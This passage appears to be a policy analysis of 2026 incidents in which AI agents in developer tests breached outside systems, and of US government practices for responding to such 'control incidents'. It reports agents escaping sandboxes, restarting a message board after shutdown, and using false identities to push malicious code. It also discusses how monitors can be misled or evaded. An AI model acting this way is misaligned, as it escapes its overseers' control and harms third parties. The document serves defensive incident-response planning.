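Most people Nextgov/FCW interviewed around the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August rejected the idea that agents had made existing security playbooks obsolete. The agents looked for exposed systems, stole credentials and moved between connected networks, as human intruders have done for years. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress expected such an attack to unfold much like one carried out by a person. Nextgov/FCW itself attributes the difference to speed and scale. CISA's November alert makes the same point about attackers' agents, saying they do not change the techniques in use.

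Vuksan makes a version of this argument about causes, writing that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, regardless of the models' abilities. That would make them similar to the poisoned dataset and counterfeit model in the Reston exercise, and the remedy would be to control more closely which packages agents can reach. The package server in OpenAI's case and the Python package in Anthropic's both fit this explanation.

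Hugging Face's response is the best evidence that victims can treat such an incident as an ordinary intrusion and don't need a new kind of playbook. It detected and contained the intrusion with standard steps before OpenAI got in touch, and without knowing that the intruder was a by-product of another company's test. It had trouble because commercial AI models refused to help, but they would also have refused during a criminal's attack.

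CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers intend, as of security. The strongest support for this is what happened after 5 July. Responders took the compromised server offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker, all steps that any handbook would recommend. But tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got onto the internet again through a new route.

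Unlike a human intruder who returns after being removed, the agents came back because the company's own schedule launched new copies. OpenAI engineers said at the August conferences that agents had found a way to bring the message board back after people shut it down. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the period when the old one was open. Cleaning a server cannot undo whatever a model has learned from such an episode, just as restoring a backup cannot repair a mail filter trained on poisoned data.

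People with different stakes in the event have called it a turning point. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency who sits on OpenAI's board, called it "an inflection point". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The events of 5 to 8 July support that view, though the company has some interest in it because novelty makes the missed warnings easier to excuse.

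Each reading is therefore right about one of the companies. Hugging Face had to shut out an intruder, and an ordinary response plan covers most of what it needed. OpenAI had to stop its own work, which took longer than shutting down one test. By 23 July its staff believed they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require developers to keep the technical means to suspend their most advanced systems. OpenAI's staff already had the means to stop the test on 27 June, but no rule required them to, and a month later they still lacked a complete list of what to switch off.

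## The October 2026 practices for incidents caused by AI agents

On 16 October 2026, three US government bodies published advice on the kind of rules that OpenAI's responders had lacked in June. The three were CISA, the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), NIST's testing and standards centre for AI.

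*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on NIST's incident response guidance and CAISSI's experience testing advanced models. The agencies kept the usual stages of incident response but changed the kind of event that triggers them.

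### What counts as a control incident

The agencies call this event an "SI control incident", or control incident for short. It occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and include policies, controls and security measures. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

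CISA's January 2025 playbook covers incidents in which AI systems are the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the cause. One event can be both kinds of incident, as when OpenAI's agents caused a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. But a control incident need not involve a computer breach. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical equipment, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

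The word "significant" brings back a threshold, which CISA had dropped from its playbook, but it is vague. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. For now, two developers could classify the same event differently.

The word "implicit" widens the category. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a server they were allowed to use, and the playbook's definition did not cover this. Under the October definition, the notes could count even without a written rule against them, provided that OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. OpenAI would still have decided whether the notes were significant.

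### Uninstructed actions and hijacked agents

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If a prompt injection in a supplier's email caused the hospital's purchasing agent to order the year's supply of gloves, the agencies would treat the order as instructed because an adversary directed it. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The false alarm at the airport in the French exercise would therefore not count as uninstructed, and neither would an attack in which criminals direct an agent against someone else's network. CISA has separate advice for defenders against such attacks, which Eddy (2026) covered in December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

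Excluding hijacked agents makes sense because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, the hospital has to find the hostile email, warn others who may have received it and filter what the agent reads. If nobody planted anything, investigators need to examine the agent's instructions and training instead of searching for an attacker.

But the two causes can occur together. The hidden instruction might ask for a single large order of gloves, and the agent might, without being told to, split it into ten small ones to stay below the amount that needs a manager's approval. The agencies leave room for such cases by saying only that they would not treat instructed actions as the "primary cause" of a control incident. The hospital should investigate both the email and the splitting of the order.

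The exclusion also depends on the cause, which nobody knows when the clerk notices the gloves, so the definition is more useful for deciding what to write in a report than for deciding whether to act.

Two further cases are unclear, partly because the agencies do not define "operator" or "adversarial source". In the Hugging Face breach, agents recruited others through a message board. If a runaway agent counted as an adversarial source, most of the 700 participants would have been following instructions, and the category would exclude the event that prompted it. The agencies presumably meant human adversaries and their tools. The second case is an ordinary user, such as a well-meaning clerk who asks the purchasing agent to split an order to avoid the paperwork. The clerk is not an adversary and may not be the operator either, so the action could count as "uninstructed" even though somebody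 asked for it. This ambiguity would often matter in a workplace, though it matters little in a developer's tests.

### An approved goal pursued by forbidden means

The hardest boundary to draw concerns an agent that breaks a rule while working faithfully towards its goal. For example, in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figures do not show how often commercial products would behave this way.

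The institute told the agent to solve the challenge but did not tell it to deceive a stranger. The agencies' test is whether someone directed the action, so an instruction to reach a goal does not authorise every way of reaching it. The agent's conduct was therefore uninstructed and went beyond the intended task. If the institute judged that conduct significant, the case would be a control incident rather than a near-miss, because the agent had already gone beyond its task when the maintainer turned it down.

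The purchasing agent example shows where the category ends. If the hospital requires approval for orders above $5,000 and the agent splits an order to avoid it, the agent has defeated a human oversight measure. If the hospital set no limit and the agent buys too many gloves from the usual supplier, it has done its job badly. The hospital could argue that an implicit rule forbade buying a year's supply, but if every disappointing result broke an implicit rule, the term would cover all malfunctions, including those unrelated to control.

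An agent that switches off security updates to keep servers running is harder to classify. Nobody told it to do that, but the company installs updates to protect its servers, not to define the agent's task or oversee it. A strict reading therefore excludes the case, while a looser one includes it on the grounds that the company implicitly expected the agent to leave security settings alone. The operator can remove the doubt by stating this restriction in the agent's instructions, which the agencies recommend anyway.

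In Anthropic's incidents, according to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks its assigned target on that basis is arguably following instructions. If it recognises that the target is real and continues, or moves on to targets nobody assigned, the case for a control incident is much stronger. The agencies list the exploitation of a misconfiguration as a possible control incident, so a human mistake in the setup does not rule one out. Investigators have to find out what the model had been told and how it responded to any sign that the instructions were wrong.

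### Near-misses

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This definition is broader than the usual idea of a near-miss in security. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, researchers at Leiden University, describe many cybersecurity near-misses as attacks that could have succeeded but were stopped just in time. They sort near-misses by whether a person or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive.

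A control near-miss does not require an attack or an intervention, so a gap in a sandbox could qualify even if no agent found it. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, which makes the risk from almost any gap foreseeable. Counting so many gaps is useful in a company's internal log, because closing a gap takes little effort before an agent uses it. It works less well for reports to the government, because the serious gaps would be hard to pick out if a developer reported every one.

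The log would be more informative if it used the Leiden distinction between people and systems. If a spending limit blocks the glove order, the hospital learns that a control works, but if a clerk happens to notice the order, the hospital was lucky and should add a control.

### Preparing and drilling

Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. The technical advice in practice 1 mostly applies familiar security measures to agents: giving them only the access they need, restricting their connections, limiting communication between them, and having a way to stop them quickly. The agencies also ask for a control policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios and that software can enforce automatically. For example, a policy might end the run and alert the on-call engineer if an agent contacts a system outside its list of permitted systems.

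Under Practice 2, which covers people and organisation, developers should set criteria for incidents and near-misses, work with independent auditors, and open a channel through which outsiders can report what an agent has done to them. CISA's own GitHub leak had shown the need for such a channel. Developers should also assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start only if senior leaders accept them. One assessment may cover several runs, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This saves work, but it's a weakness if a later run uses a more capable model than the first.

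The agencies want drills and simulations to cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A tabletop exercise is a good way to practise the decisions. The facilitator could open with OpenAI's alert of 27 June: agents are leaving one another messages, no outsider has come to harm, and stopping would lose a week's work. The players have to say who decides whether to stop and which written criterion applies. Later, the facilitator could reveal that the same model is running in four other tests, to see whether anybody has a list of where it is running. Staff can test the stop mechanism separately by ending a harmless run and timing how long the last copy takes to stop.

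Companies that could be victims also need to run drills. SANS, a security training organisation, has published a self-check that covers whether a company's plan addresses a breach of the company's systems by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. It also covers whether the company has run a tabletop with at least two serious incidents in the same week. The Reston scenario had several threads, but none involved a runaway test at a supplier.

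### Detecting an incident and deciding to stop

Practices 3 and 4 cover detection. Developers should define each agent's boundaries and monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. They can also place canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not be. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. The agencies also advise treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Many monitors are themselves language models, so text in a transcript could mislead them just as a planted email misleads the purchasing agent.

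Under Practice 6, developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The monitoring trigger is the most demanding because it stops an agent that may have done nothing wrong. A developer that continues a test without its monitor is relying on the agent to behave while nobody can check.

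Software should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Staff should then revoke any credentials the agents obtained, rebuild the compromised environments and remove anything that would let the activity resume, such as hidden communication channels. The agencies want senior leaders to approve a restart. Stopping agents automatically but waiting for approval to restart them makes sense for tests, where a mistaken stop usually wastes computing time, but it's riskier for an agent in daily use, which may be halfway through an order.

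Pausing "similar" agents requires deciding what counts as similar. After the breach, OpenAI needed nine days to find and stop the last version of its research model. A developer could keep an up-to-date list of every run with its model family, test environment and shared credentials, and decide beforehand which of these similarities should trigger a pause.

Automatic rules still leave borderline alerts for people to decide. The containment decision tree that Saul (2026) of Amazon Web Services recommends includes the question "What's the cost of doing nothing?" That question would have been useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could easily estimate what they would lose by stopping the test, while the harm from letting it run was uncertain and fell largely on another company.

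### Preserving evidence

Under practice 5, developers preserve the model's weights, its intermediate checkpoints, the environments where it ran, and the sandbox and network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. They also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped records of the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning.

The agencies include actions that the system rejected. Conventional logs often mainly cover what an intruder achieved, but blocked attempts show what the agent was trying to do. If the purchasing agent's first five attempts to pay an unknown supplier were blocked and the sixth went through, the blocked attempts are evidence about both the agent's behaviour and the control that eventually failed.

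This advice conflicts with part of practice 1. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning environments that an operator discards after each task, so that agents cannot build a lasting foothold. Discarding the environment also destroys evidence. A developer that follows both practices needs to send the logs elsewhere as they are created and keep the environment long enough to check for alerts.

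Under the practices, humans should verify the key facts, and investigators should cross-check AI-produced analysis with models from a different family than the one involved in the incident. A model from the same family may share the tendencies under investigation and misjudge them. This advice applies to work like that of METR and Redwood Research, which used AI agents for much of their reading of the OpenAI transcripts.

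Developers should also check whether similar agents took part or whether the same control failed elsewhere. In a test with hundreds of agents, this check may take longer than explaining the actions of the agent that raised the alarm.

### Conditions for restarting

Practice 7 covers when to resume, a question that OpenAI answered badly in July. According to National Law Review, the agencies ask developers to complete several steps before they restart:

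- rebuild from verified copies of the weights, software and tool settings
- fix or report the vulnerabilities that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work
- check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions
- record the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts

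The replay is a sensible minimum, but it tests only the route the agent has already used. After OpenAI blocked the flaw that agents exploited in June, agents found another way out. A developer that heeds the agencies' warning about agents and weaknesses would add a period of testing in which people and other AI systems look for new routes.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies also ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. If a developer resumes training with the old records, a successful escape may already have earned a reward. If the developer penalises only the runs in which a monitor caught the agent, the model may learn to avoid the monitor rather than the behaviour. Conventional recovery plans have no such step because an ordinary server does not learn from the way it is repaired.

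### Whom to notify

Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting, which the agencies want throughout an incident. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or used, even if they were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, this would include the outsider whose account the agents used to store stolen credentials. Developers should also give the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the companies that supply models, tests and infrastructure.

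The developer also has to make any reports the law requires, including to CISA and law enforcement. It may then send CAISSI and SISC voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses, which should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and what caused them. The agencies also want developers to share details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

That standard allows long delays, such as the 84 days before OpenAI's notice to Australia. TechRadar adds that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Detection took up some of that time, and a notification deadline would not speed it up. A useful deadline would begin when the developer first has reason to suspect that an agent reached someone else's system.

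### The practices and the 2025 playbook compared

| | AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (2025) | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that jeopardises an AI system, related systems or their information without lawful authority | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's limits or oversight; near-misses |
| Responsible party | AI providers, developers and adopters with something to report | The organisation training or evaluating the agent; possibly its deployer |
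| First action | Share what is known with CISA, even if unconfirmed | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones and save the evidence |
| Recipient of reports | CISA, through JCDC, which may pass them on | Affected parties, authorities where the law requires it, CAISSI and SISC, the public |
| Legal protection for reporters | The 2015 information-sharing law, for threat indicators and defensive measures while it is in force | No new protection; the 2015 law may cover some of the contents |
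| Binding force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The practices contain much of what CISA left out of its playbook, including how to stop an agent, handle evidence and restart. The playbook remains the better guide for an organisation under attack, and a developer whose agent breaks into another company may need both. Neither document covers some events, such as the hospital's purchasing agent ordering too many gloves from the usual supplier, because nobody has attacked the agent and it has broken no limit. Until NIST revises its own guidance, the hospital has only general incident advice for such an event.

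Legal protection is the weakest part of the arrangement. An exploit that an agent used would probably qualify as a threat indicator under the 2015 law. CAISSI and SISC most want an explanation of how a training run encouraged the agent to ignore its limits, but that is much less certain to qualify. The law's liability protection is also tied to a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. CISA belongs to that department, but NIST is part of the Commerce Department and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a developer that emails the same report to all three may have different protection for each copy.

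Congress could extend the protection or require the reports. One Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. If the bill defines a security incident as NIST does, suppliers would still not have to report a control incident that involved no breach.

### Reactions from industry and lawyers

According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used to test AI models. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga made the sharpest published criticism, arguing in TechRadar that the agencies wrote for AI developers and forgot their victims. He counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and more than 80 by his own tally. About half of the incidents reached an outside party,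 and none of the outside parties he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

The criticism is partly fair. Practice 8 tells a developer to warn its victims, but the practices give no steps for a victim that nobody has warned. Hugging Face managed with an ordinary response, so victims may not need an entirely new plan, but they do need to know how to reach the developer and which records to request. NIST plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and that work would be a natural place for this advice.

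The Mitiga executive also objects that the monitoring list omits identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent acts. His company has an interest in the point because it sells help with investigating identity records. The agencies could add identity systems to the list in one line, and they do deal with identity elsewhere. They limit agents' access, tell responders to revoke credentials and, as ExecutiveGov notes, refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens.

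He also objects that the definition excludes hijacked agents. CISA's playbook covers most of these cases, because a criminal who hijacks an agent acts without lawful authority. The exclusion does harm only if companies use it to decide which alerts to respond to.

Lawyers have focused on the legal and commercial effects the voluntary practices could have. Frances Green of the law firm Epstein Becker Green expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. In National Law Review, she describes the document as the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of AI agents. That overlooks the joint guidance on agents that CISA, the NSA and four allied governments published in May. The October document covers a newer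 subject, what a developer does after its own agent misbehaves.

Green advises companies to reconcile the evidence practices with their rules on privacy, retention and litigation before an incident. Transcripts may contain personal data that a company has promised to delete. She notes that the agencies do not address legal privilege and suggests that companies have a lawyer direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. Privilege generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a company can withhold its lawyers' assessment and still give victims the timeline and transcripts.

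If Green is right about the benchmark, the practices could also discourage some of the behaviour they recommend. A developer that records 200 near-misses creates evidence that it knew its controls were weak, while a less careful developer that keeps no log has nothing to disclose. Courts and insurers could offset this by treating the lack of a log as worse than a log with many near-misses.

Eurasia Review's op-ed calls for an international record of failures and near-misses, with each report describing the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A common format would help when a British institute tests an American model on another company's servers. The October practices do not create an international record, since voluntary reports go to two US agencies, one of them part of the NSA. Foreign developers may hesitate to send an intelligence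 service details of how their agents break into systems.

AI safety researchers do not appear to have published a detailed assessment of the practices. Two of the questions that METR proposed after the Hugging Face breach would strengthen practice 7. Before restarting, developers could ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fix addresses its cause.

### How far incident response extends to autonomous behaviour

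Much of the existing method applies well to incidents caused by AI agents. An organisation with a runaway agent still needs someone with authority to stop it, records that the agent cannot alter, people who have rehearsed their decisions, and a way to warn others. A written rule could have prevented OpenAI's mistake of 27 June without any advance in AI research.

The method also depends on somebody noticing the event. Developers can read an agent's transcripts and often its written reasoning, while ordinary security teams have no such record of a human intruder's thinking. But agents may behave differently when they detect a test, and there are so many transcripts that developers have to rely on AI monitors. An agent can also do harm through an action that looks routine, such as sending a message, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

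Containment works while the operator controls the machines and credentials the agent depends on. The agencies identify two exceptions that developers should prevent: agents copying model weights, and agents running models where nobody monitors them. If an agent copied a model to a computer outside the developer's control, the developer's shutdown mechanism would no longer work on that copy. The response would then be more like a search for stolen property, with cloud companies and law enforcement doing much of the work. The agencies' emphasis on prevention is reasonable because developers may be able to contain little after the copy is made.

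Recovery is the hardest phase of incident response to apply to AI incidents because it assumes a known-good state to return to. For most software, a verified backup from before the attack is enough, because a technician can check that the files match a trusted copy. The same check can show that nobody has altered a model's weights, but not that the model behaves well. In a control incident, the unaltered model may be the cause.

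Behaviour has to be tested, and tests give only a probability, as they do when investigators try to reproduce a failure. If a flawed model misbehaved in about 8% of independent runs, the rate in the British institute's evaluation, a developer would need roughly 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. For a behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs, it would need about 3,000. Both figures assume the model behaves in the test as it would in real work.

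Restarting a system after a control incident is therefore more like deciding to release a product than repairing a hacked server. The agencies partly acknowledge this by asking senior leaders to accept the risk and staff to record any that remains. They do not set an acceptable level of risk, and incident response has no method for setting one. If tests keep finding the same behaviour, the developer has to retrain the model, restrict it to tasks where the behaviour can do little harm, or stop using it. OpenAI withdrew its research model after the breach, and an ordinary plan for restoring a compromised network has no equivalent step.
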